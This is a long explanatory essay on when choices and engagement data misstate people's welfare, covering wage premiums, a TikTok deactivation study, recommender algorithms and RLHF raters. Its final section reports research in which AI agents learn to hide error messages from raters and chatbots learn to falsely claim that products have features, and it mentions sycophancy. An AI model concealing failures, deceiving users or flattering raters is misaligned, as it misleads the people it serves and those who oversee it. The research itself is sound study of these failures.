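In wage data, the feature missing from the model is often a trait of the worker rather than the job. According to the theory of equalizing differences, employers must pay more to fill unpleasant or dangerous jobs, so the extra pay should show how much workers dislike those conditions. But Brown, in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, noted that earlier studies had fairly often found premiums that were statistically insignificant or had the wrong sign. Taken literally, a negative premium for danger means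 that workers will give up pay to face more danger.

A likelier explanation is that some workers are more productive in ways that don't appear in the data. They can command higher pay, and they may give up some of it for a safer job. Suppose any given worker earns €2 an hour more for each extra unit of risk and €4 more for each extra unit of productivity. If workers' productivity is 0.75 units lower for each extra unit of risk in their jobs, the estimated premium for a unit of risk is €2 + €4 × (−0.75) = −€1 an hour.

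Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, studied how serious this problem is likely to be. They modeled workers with different tastes who choose among combinations of pay and working conditions, and assumed that the economist can't observe part of each worker's productivity. They found that the resulting bias could be "surprisingly large".

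One possible remedy is to compare the same worker's pay in different jobs, which removes the effect of constant differences in productivity between workers, but not of changes in a worker's own productivity. A worker who gets better at her job and is promoted to a safer, better-paid one still appears to have demanded more money to give up danger.

### Choices that can't compare two situations

Better records would correct all of these errors. But Kőszegi and Rabin describe cases in which even perfect records of a perfectly rational person's choices would not reveal her welfare. Someone who shares her money whenever she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier if nobody had given her the chance. Her choices are the same in both cases because she only chooses whether to share, never whether to have the option.

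Armstrong and Mindermann's result depended on planners that might be irrational. Kőszegi and Rabin show that assuming full rationality doesn't solve the problem if people care about which options they have, as well as which one they end up with. For example, an economist who sees a woman share might conclude that opportunities to share make her better off, when they may make her worse off.

### A product people use and wish away

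Social media may be a large-scale example. The usual measure of a product's value compares using it with being the only person who doesn't. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong comparison, since the question is often whether the product's existence makes people better off.

Let U be the value to a student of using a platform that others use, and N the value of staying off it while others use it. A world in which nobody uses it counts as zero. For a free product, the two measures are:

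$$\text{standard surplus} = U - N \qquad \text{surplus from the product's existence} = U$$

If being left out is bad enough, N is far below zero, so the first measure can be positive while the second is negative. The student is then in what Bursztyn and colleagues call a *product market trap*. She is right to use the platform, given that everyone else does, but would prefer that nobody did.

The researchers tested this on American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked each user what payment she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked what she would need if all the other participating students at her university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked her to choose between deactivating every participating student's account, including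 her own, and leaving things as they were. The researchers varied the money attached to the options until they had narrowed her valuation to a $20 range.

The students had a reason to answer truthfully. For the first question, a computer would draw an offer at random, and a selected student would receive that offer if it was above the lowest payment she had said she would accept. Overstating that payment couldn't raise the offer and might make her miss a deal she wanted. In the final choice, the other students would receive just enough to compensate them, so concern for their losses shouldn't have affected her answer.

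| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only she would leave | $55 | $47 |
| She would leave after the others were asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part would leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The standard surplus, in the first row, has the opposite sign to the figure in the last row. The two TikTok figures give U = −24 and N = −79, so the average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than if no participant had it. Ninety-two percent of TikTok users wanted to be paid to leave on their own, and 60% would pay for everyone to leave, so at least 52% must have done both. For Instagram, the minimum is 32%.

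Some people use Instagram or TikTok even though they would rather live without it. When asked why, 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, so the kind of temptation discussed earlier may also contribute.

The evidence for TikTok is stronger than for Instagram. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at +$10. Only 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among those who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The average valuation among all student users could therefore be positive. The TikTok sample had a similar selection problem, and only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% would give up money for a joint four-week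 break.

No joint deactivation took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, students in the Instagram survey thought there was a 45% chance that the researchers would recruit that many. A dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones, might also have lowered the value in the last row. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can give up without feeling excluded. Students valued everyone having map apps less than having the apps themselves, but the value stayed clearly positive.

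Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief, that including students who didn't use TikTok raised the average amount people would give up for a joint deactivation from $24 to $43. They also point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. An economist who relied on the standard surplus would count this extra demand as a benefit to users.

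### Finding the mistake and the preference together

The students in a product market trap needn't be making any mistake. For cases where people do make mistakes, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose inferring both the mistake and the preference from people's choices. They start with choices where the preference is obvious, such as more money over less, so that a person's bets reveal her beliefs. If those beliefs differ from the real probabilities, Kőszegi and Rabin look for a general theory of the mistake and use it to interpret choices where the preference isn't obvious.

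Their example in the earlier paper is a woman betting on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. This costs her $2.50 on average, and she makes the opposite choice when she hasn't seen any flips. After three tails, she favors heads in the same way. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other becomes more likely.

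Now she chooses between two bets on fruit, again after three heads:

| | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| The bet she takes | 4 apples | 4 oranges |
| The bet she rejects | 5 oranges | 5 apples |

To explain this, an economist who assumes she knows the coin is fair must infer that she would rather have four than five of at least one of the fruits, which reverses her obvious preference for more. The choice makes sense once the economist knows that she thinks tails is more likely, because she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges if the coin lands tails. If she puts the chance of tails at 70%, and each extra fruit of a kind is worth the same to her, an orange must be worth more than about 1.8 apples. Her choice still reveals that she prefers oranges, even though her belief about the coin is wrong.

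The method works only when money is equally valuable to the person choosing, whatever happens. An investor who would lose her savings in a crash might bet on one as insurance, so the bet wouldn't show that she expects a crash.

Economists also need the right theory of the mistake to infer a preference from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics, and would commit to that now if she could. In labor, she asks for them. Two theories could explain her wrong prediction, and they imply opposite preferences. She may have *projection bias*, which means that she underestimates how much her preferences will change with her condition. In that case, she didn't appreciate how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is the better guide to what she prefers. Or she may have a self-control problem, in which case her earlier choice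 is the better guide.

Further evidence can sometimes distinguish projection bias from a self-control problem. If people's plans for the same future occasion depend on how they feel today, projection bias is the better explanation, because a self-control problem does not account for that pattern. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and colleagues (2002) in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a dose of a heroin substitute to be received on the same future occasion. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who needed one.

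Economists now use this general approach in applied work. In *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, a guide for researchers, Rees-Jones (2024) writes that the approach's value "no longer needs to be taken on faith".

### Ranking only what choices never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid choosing a theory of the mistake. Roughly, they rank x above y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available. They prove that this ranking has no cycles, and that no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some of her choices.

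They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are circumstances that may affect a choice but that a planner wouldn't treat as relevant to the person's welfare. Examples are when she chooses and which option is the default. The pregnant woman makes opposite choices at two times, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other. It also doesn't rank the options for Alice, who prefers the café from a distance and the donut at the shop's door. A planner who follows the criterion can't act on a reversed preference in these cases, but also gets no guidance from it.

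The criterion protects people only from mistakes they make in some of the situations the economist observes but not in others. If a person makes the same mistake in all of them, no choice contradicts the mistaken ranking. This is why the criterion ranked cornflakes above muesli for the cereal customer, who liked muesli better.

Critics object that the criterion leaves too many options unranked. If an economist applied it literally to the canteen's records, a single salad in a hundred days would stop it from ranking curry above salad. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually chooses every option, so the criterion could not rank any of them for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some options will stay unranked and advise economists to do the same. They also show that when a person's inconsistencies are minor, an economist can ignore them and still get approximately the right ranking.

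For larger conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set some choices aside, such as those a person made when she was confused or manipulated. But the result can depend on which choices are set aside. An economist who sets aside what the woman chose in labor will conclude that she is better off without anesthetics, while one who sets aside her earlier plan will conclude the opposite. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the pattern of choices can't settle which economist is right.

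They also depart from the traditional defense of choice as a standard, arguing that an economist can respect choices simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect some underlying objective. On this view, there is no hidden preference that the economist could infer backwards. In later work, Bernheim argued that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual difficulties. Many economists also worry that anyone who overrules people's choices will put her own values in place of theirs. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that their method infers a person's goals from her own behavior, and that the traditional approach also relies on assumptions that choices can't test.

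Defenders of revealed preference can claim the social media experiment as support. Students who give up money so that everyone will leave TikTok are also making a choice, and Bursztyn and colleagues use that choice to measure welfare. The mistake was to use a student's decision about her own account to judge whether she gains from the platform's existence. Likewise, the canteen's customer chose well, and the error was in the economist's records. The defense is less convincing for the coin bets, because treating them as what the woman really wants means supposing that she likes betting on tails after a run of heads, even when it costs her money.

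## When do more clicks and more time mean a user is worse off?

Many of the students who would have paid for a joint break from TikTok were still using it. A *recommender system*, the software that decides what each user sees next, learns from what people watch. In that data, the time those students spent on the app looks the same as time spent by someone who is glad the app exists.

Platforms have to select somehow. On Twitter, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people write about 400 million posts a day and each user reads a few hundred. A platform typically predicts how likely the user is to do various things with each post, then adds up the predictions with a weight for each action:

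$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots$$

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). The weights on these predictions contain a model of human behavior. For example, a positive weight on replies reflects the assumption that people reply to the kind of thing they want to see more of.

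Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a woman has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. She has a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 5% chance of replying to tell its author off. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.47 and the political post 1.37, so she sees the political post first. If both had a weight of 1, the photo would score 0.21 and the political post 0.07, so she would see the photo first.

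### A user with two selves

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and hopes that someone will move it out of reach. The host, seeing how much she ate, might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem in online media. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from its assumptions about how people behave and not from a wish for profit.

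The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and her session goes as follows:

1. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q, the *span* of the content. A video it wants is worth v points on average. Watching any video costs W points, the value of whatever else she could be doing.
2. Once the reflective self has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost W.
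3. After each video, the impulsive self plays the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. She can leave only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't, which gives

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

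The reflective self can predict all this and opens the app only if the net value is positive. The platform's data show session length but not net value.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each wanted video gains her a point and each unwanted one loses her a point. The table compares five feeds.

| Feed | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
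| Longer span (q = 0.875, p = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.83) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | She stays away | 0 |

A platform that assumes longer sessions mean happier users will conclude that the user prefers the moreish feed to the original. This is a pairwise reversal, because the original is worth 5 points to her and the moreish one 2. The platform would also see the same average session length on the second and third feeds, although one is worth four times as much to her as the other.

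If the platform can change only the moreishness, p, it will keep raising p as long as doing so lengthens sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions a user will tolerate leave her with a net value of exactly zero. If the content then becomes slightly more moreish, she quits altogether, even though every earlier change seemed to be an improvement when tested. She may then avoid an app on which she would spend hours if she opened it.

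The user in this model never does worse on average than she would without the platform, because her reflective self can always stay away, but she does worse than she would with a better feed. A user who underestimated her own impulsiveness, like naive Alice walking past the donut shop, could end up worse off than without the platform. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the true ones, a normative assumption that records of her viewing could not confirm.

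### Which extra minutes are good news?

The formulas give a simple rule for feeds whose wanted videos are equally valuable. Suppose a change to the feed makes sessions longer, and a share s of the extra videos are ones she wanted. Each of those gains her v − W and each of the others costs her W, so she is better off if s(v − W) is greater than (1 − s)W, or

$$s > \frac{W}{v}$$

With v = 2 and W = 1, the user must want more than half of the extra videos for the longer session to make her better off. The threshold falls to one in five if a wanted video is worth five times her other options, and rises to nearly all of them if a wanted video is barely better than those options. Longer sessions are therefore most misleading when the content is pleasant but not much better than doing something else.

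A change that increases the span but lowers the value of each video can also make sessions longer and worse, even without impulsive behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. If two videos worth 3 points each solve a user's problem, she gains 4 points after subtracting 1 point per video for her time. If she needs five videos worth 1.5 points each, she gains only 2.5, but the platform records more than twice as much viewing.

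Moreishness can be good for a user, because content that appeals to her impulsive self may also be more enjoyable for her reflective one. Suppose the value of a wanted video rises with moreishness, from 2 to 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens her sessions from 5 videos to 6 and raises their net value from 5 points to 6. As p rises further, her sessions keep getting longer but their net value falls, and at p ≈ 0.9 she watches nearly 14 videos and gains nothing. A platform could correctly learn from early tests that engagement tracks welfare, then keep increasing moreishness past the point where that is true.

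Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly optimal for the user when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

A platform can try to find out which kind of content it has by asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when q is greater than p and v is at least 2W, satisfaction rises with session length, because a very long session is more likely to come from lasting interest than from a lasting impulse. When p is greater than q, satisfaction eventually falls.

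However, such a survey can make a feed look good for users when it has made them worse off. The moreish feed in the table has q = 0.8 and p = 0.75, so users would report more satisfaction after longer sessions, even though switching to that feed cut the net value of a session from 5 points to 2. The platform would have to compare satisfaction between feeds to detect this loss.

Session lengths alone can't show whether a user is worse off, however many the platform collects, because swapping p and q doesn't change their distribution. If v is 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 is worth 14 points a session, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 is worth 2, even though sessions average six videos on both.

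### The bug that raised revenue

Microsoft tests changes to its search engine, Bing, by splitting users at random between the current version and a new one. In one test, a bug gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that these users each made over 10% more distinct queries, and that revenue per user rose by over 30%. Executives had made query share and revenue per search two of Bing's top long-term goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

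The explanation is that people who can't find what they want search again, and that ads look more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong with the first measure by splitting it into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

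The first part, the number of users, can't help judge an experiment, because the design fixes how many users are in each group. The team decided that more sessions per user were a good sign, since satisfied people come back, and made this a key part of how Bing judges experiments. More queries per session were usually a bad sign, though the old measure had counted them in Bing's favor, which is a weight reversal. But people also stop searching when they give up, so the team wanted queries per session to fall only as long as users still completed their tasks.

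In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the number of sessions is a better measure of how well off users are than the length of those sessions, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But this is still a model of human behavior, and it would fail for the students who went back to TikTok because everyone else was there.

Amazon had a similar experience with pop-up ads, which won its tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. Linden (2012), recalling a problem "we had at Amazon", says the ads stayed up for months before the company could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and revenue in the long term.

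An unexpected rise in revenue doesn't always mean that users are worse off. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing that raised revenue by 12%, enough to set off an alarm for suspected bugs. The increase was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of user experience did not significantly worsen. Microsoft repeated the test several times over a long period with the same result. The team needed the other measures, as well as revenue, to distinguish this change from the bug.

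### Angry faces and hidden posts

Facebook added five reactions to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. In 2017, its ranking algorithm began counting each of these as five likes, as Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The theory was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. One employee warned that the change could favor controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, and later to zero.

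After Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence (Nieman Lab, 2021). Engagement didn't change, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a commentator's note on the story. If so, the extra weight had made the feed nastier without increasing engagement.

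The usual account exaggerates the role of anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love influenced the feed far more overall. It is also unclear whether the correct weight on anger was negative. Someone who reacts angrily to a report of a local injustice may be glad to have read it. The findings about misinformation and violence show that the weight was too high for the good of the feed, but not what the people who pressed the button wanted.

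Comments are just as ambiguous. In 2018, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones that spread. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports his example, a post about things white people are guilty of saying. It had 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed.

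Signals of dislike can be misread too. Facebook normally treats hiding a post as strong evidence that the user didn't want to see it. But Tas and Wang (2015), in *A Better Understanding of "Hide"*, describe a small group of users who hid almost every post in their feed, including posts they had just liked or commented on. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it* explains that these users were hiding posts they had finished with, the way people archive email.

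For these people only, Facebook gave less weight to hiding, and they began to see more posts from the friends and pages they followed. Tas and Wang warned page owners to expect more hidden posts overall, because people who hide everything would now have more to hide. The extra hides looked like dislike but were a side effect of serving those users better.

### A search without a click

Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" into a search engine can read the exchange rate at the top of the results page and close it without clicking anything. Search companies have traditionally counted a search that ends this way as a failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) examined several thousand Google searches after which users neither clicked nor entered another query for 24 hours. They judged how many of these a perfect results page could have answered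 by itself.

| Searches that a results page could have answered | On a phone | On a computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds. The researchers checked the pages Google had actually returned and found that between 8% and 15% of the abandoned searches in each group could have been answered but weren't. Even on American phones, probably fewer than half of the abandoned searches had succeeded. The researchers couldn't ask people what they were looking for, so all of these findings rest on guesses.

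A missing click was therefore still more often a sign of failure than of success, and a learner that always treated it as failure would usually have been right. It would have been wrong about searches for the weather, exchange rates and phone numbers, where a better results page gets fewer clicks. A company that judged its pages by clicks alone would learn to stop showing the answer on them. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiselava and colleagues, 2016) notes that the problem is worse on phones, because search companies try harder there to satisfy people directly on the results page.

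### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking algorithm with 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

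The results below show how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Users want to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users want to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

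Overall, the algorithm matched what users said they wanted slightly better than no ranking did. For political tweets it did worse, although Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. The effect for political tweets was small (−0.18 SD), and doesn't mean that users disliked most of the ones they saw.

The researchers then simulated a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's version. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People's stated wishes may be a better guide than their clicks to what they want, but not a good guide to what would improve political debate.

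The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study observed each person at only one point in time. It also can't show which of the ten predicted actions caused the algorithm's errors.

Epstein and colleagues have since found a likely candidate. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 American users of X and compared the values expressed in the posts, such as caring or tradition, with the values each user said they held. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings of values are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. Posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of +0.30 with the users' values. Among those posts, the ones X's algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15.

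The users' own actions varied in how well they matched their values:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Liking | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other action, they would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They found less misalignment among Republicans, and a repeat of the study found very slight alignment for that group.

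This explanation is plausible but unproven. The data on individual actions came from only 149 people, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Values also aren't quite the same as reading preferences, since someone who ranks caring above power may still want news about the powerful.

### Users who hide what they enjoy

The users described so far don't think about the algorithm, but many people do. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a user who doesn't click on a post that interests her because she expects the platform to show her too many similar ones.

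Suppose a user would get 1 point of enjoyment from a cat video. She believes that if she watches it, the platform will replace ten later videos worth 0.5 points each with cat videos worth only 0.2 each, because she soon tires of cats. She would gain 1 point now but lose 3 later, so she scrolls past. A learner that assumes her actions depend only on the video in front of her infers that she doesn't like cat videos. Her choice was rational, but the inferred preference has the wrong sign because the learner's model of her omits how she expects the platform to respond.

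Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this behavior in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player and 750 participants. They told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, even though the player worked the same way for both.

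The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people pressed the like and dislike buttons more often and spent less time on each song, apparently to give the algorithm more information. A learner that used listening time as a measure of enjoyment would have inferred that they liked the music less.

The experiment shows that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but not how often this reverses the preference inferred from their behavior. The best evidence of reversals comes from what participants wrote afterwards. One sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. About 47% described adapting their behavior on real platforms, but this figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT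 classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely.

The Blink-182 fan probably did get better recommendations as a result. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such behavior can help a platform as long as it keeps the same algorithm and wants roughly what the user wants. But the data can be misleading if the platform uses it for something else. A playlist of her favorite songs, for example, would include one she hates. A new algorithm that gets more likes than the old one may also be worse, if users are pressing the like button to change what it recommends.

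Some of the harm falls on other people. Cen and colleagues cite a model by Haupt and colleagues (2023) in which users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, which particularly affects minorities. But *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) shows that even when everyone rates items truthfully, a system that explores too little can learn the majority's tastes perfectly and ignore the minority's. If some majority users overrate the items that the minority likes, the minority can get better recommendations without making the majority's worse.

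By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not act strategically, because few would make the effort, and that those who do will mainly be helping creators they like. The music experiment counts against the first prediction, but its participants had just read a description of the algorithm, which users of real platforms rarely get.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry recommend designing algorithms that give users no reason to act strategically, for example by letting users choose among several algorithms. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) studied such a choice in an experiment that first measured participants' preferences. Participants picked options they valued more when the algorithm served only their interests.

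### Doesn't engagement usually track value?

Much of the evidence supports the view that these cases are exceptions. Most people who hide a post dislike it. X users follow, like and repost things that match their values. Twitter's ranking slightly improved the feed overall, though not for politics. A platform that ignored behavior would have to rely on surveys, which produce far less data.

Actions are the strongest evidence of what users value when people take them to choose what they or their friends will see, such as following an account or reposting. Actions that can also express annoyance or failure, such as replying or searching again, are much weaker evidence. Time spent is also weak evidence when consuming content makes people want more of it. Even deliberate approval, such as a thumbs-up, can mislead when a chatbot flatters its user. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update illustrated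 this danger in 2025.

Sometimes the problem is that one action reflects two things. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* describes two randomized experiments with the French public employment service. Job seekers' applications depended both on how much they would like a job and on how likely they were to get it. The researchers show that ranking vacancies by what people apply for generally doesn't serve them best, and that a good ranking requires estimating the two separately and then combining them.

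Correcting a feed from outside can also backfire, because the algorithm learns from the correction. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large randomized experiment in which a short-video platform temporarily promoted certain content to weaken the loop between what people watched and what they saw next. After the campaign ended, the algorithm, updated with users' responses to it, reinforced the same loop. A test of users' immediate reactions would have missed this effect.

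## When do human raters prefer the worse answer?

In RLHF, developers ask people directly which answer is better, which avoids some of the guesswork of interpreting clicks. But the inferred preference still reverses if raters pick the worse answer more often than the better one. As with the wrong button presses at the canteen, carelessness alone can't cause that, so something has to make the worse answer look better.

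### Failures the rater can't see

AI agents do much of their work out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, imagine an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages. They assume that the rater is Boltzmann-rational, but that she compares what she believes happened, which may differ from what did happen. If o and o′ are two logs and G is the total true reward, she prefers the first with probability

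$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o'])}}$$

where E[G | o] is the total she expects after reading log o. A standard RLHF learner assumes that she saw everything, so it mistakes how good the work looked for how good it was.

In the simplest example, the agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It earns 10 more points if the CUDA installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also switch off error messages, but it loses a further r points if this hides a failure, because the user dislikes concealment.

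If the log says nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Let h be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure. She then values the silent log at 1 − h(5 + r) points, while a log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. She prefers the silent log whenever

$$h < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure will still prefer the silent log to an honest error message, because nothing may have gone wrong. A hidden failure is 1 point worse than a visible one, so this is a pairwise reversal. If r is zero, the two failures are equally bad, so the rater's preference for the hidden one is false but is not a reversal.

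The effect on the agent depends on how likely the installation is to work and how suspicious the rater is. The table uses r = 1.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% chance of success) | Value to a rater with h = 50% | True value (10% chance of success) | Value to a rater with h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
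| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the chance of success is 50%, the agent should try CUDA and leave any errors visible, but RLHF would teach it to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with a reference policy, the agent's policy leads raters to overestimate its work by more on average and also makes the work look better to them. Here they overestimate it by 1.5 points if the errors are hidden and by zero if they are visible.

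A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop, but the rater would take the silent log as a sign that the agent is hiding something. RLHF therefore favors attempting the installation and leaving the errors visible, even though this loses 3.5 points. This is *overjustification*, in which raters underestimate the agent's work by less than they do under the reference policy, but the work is worse.

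Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks best to raters but isn't, it shows at least one of these two failures when compared with a truly best policy that raters rank lower. The proof applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

In four tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never chose the best policy, while a version that correctly accounted for the rater's beliefs chose it in three. That version failed in the fourth test because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so the rater's comparisons can't show how much she values each kind of success separately. All of these examples are artificial, so they show how a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

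### Ratings that come too early

Even after reading a whole answer, a rater may have to guess what will happen if she follows it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant. A shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. She scores 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If she buys a product with the feature, her score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, which is at most 1.

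Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells her so, and she keeps her money and scores 0. A dishonest one says that one of them does, so she buys it and scores −1. But if she rates the conversation before the television arrives, and thinks there is a probability q that the claim is true, she expects to score up to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. So she will prefer the false answer if she thinks it is more likely true than false.

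Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play both the shopper and the rater. They trained smaller chatbot models on its comparisons, which it made either straight after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. When it judged straight away, the result was a true reversal, since its satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the chatbot served the shopper worse and the shopper's true score fell below zero.

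Two hundred people then tested two trained chatbots, with half using each one. Participants rated their chatbot after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers had learned whether it met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
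| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

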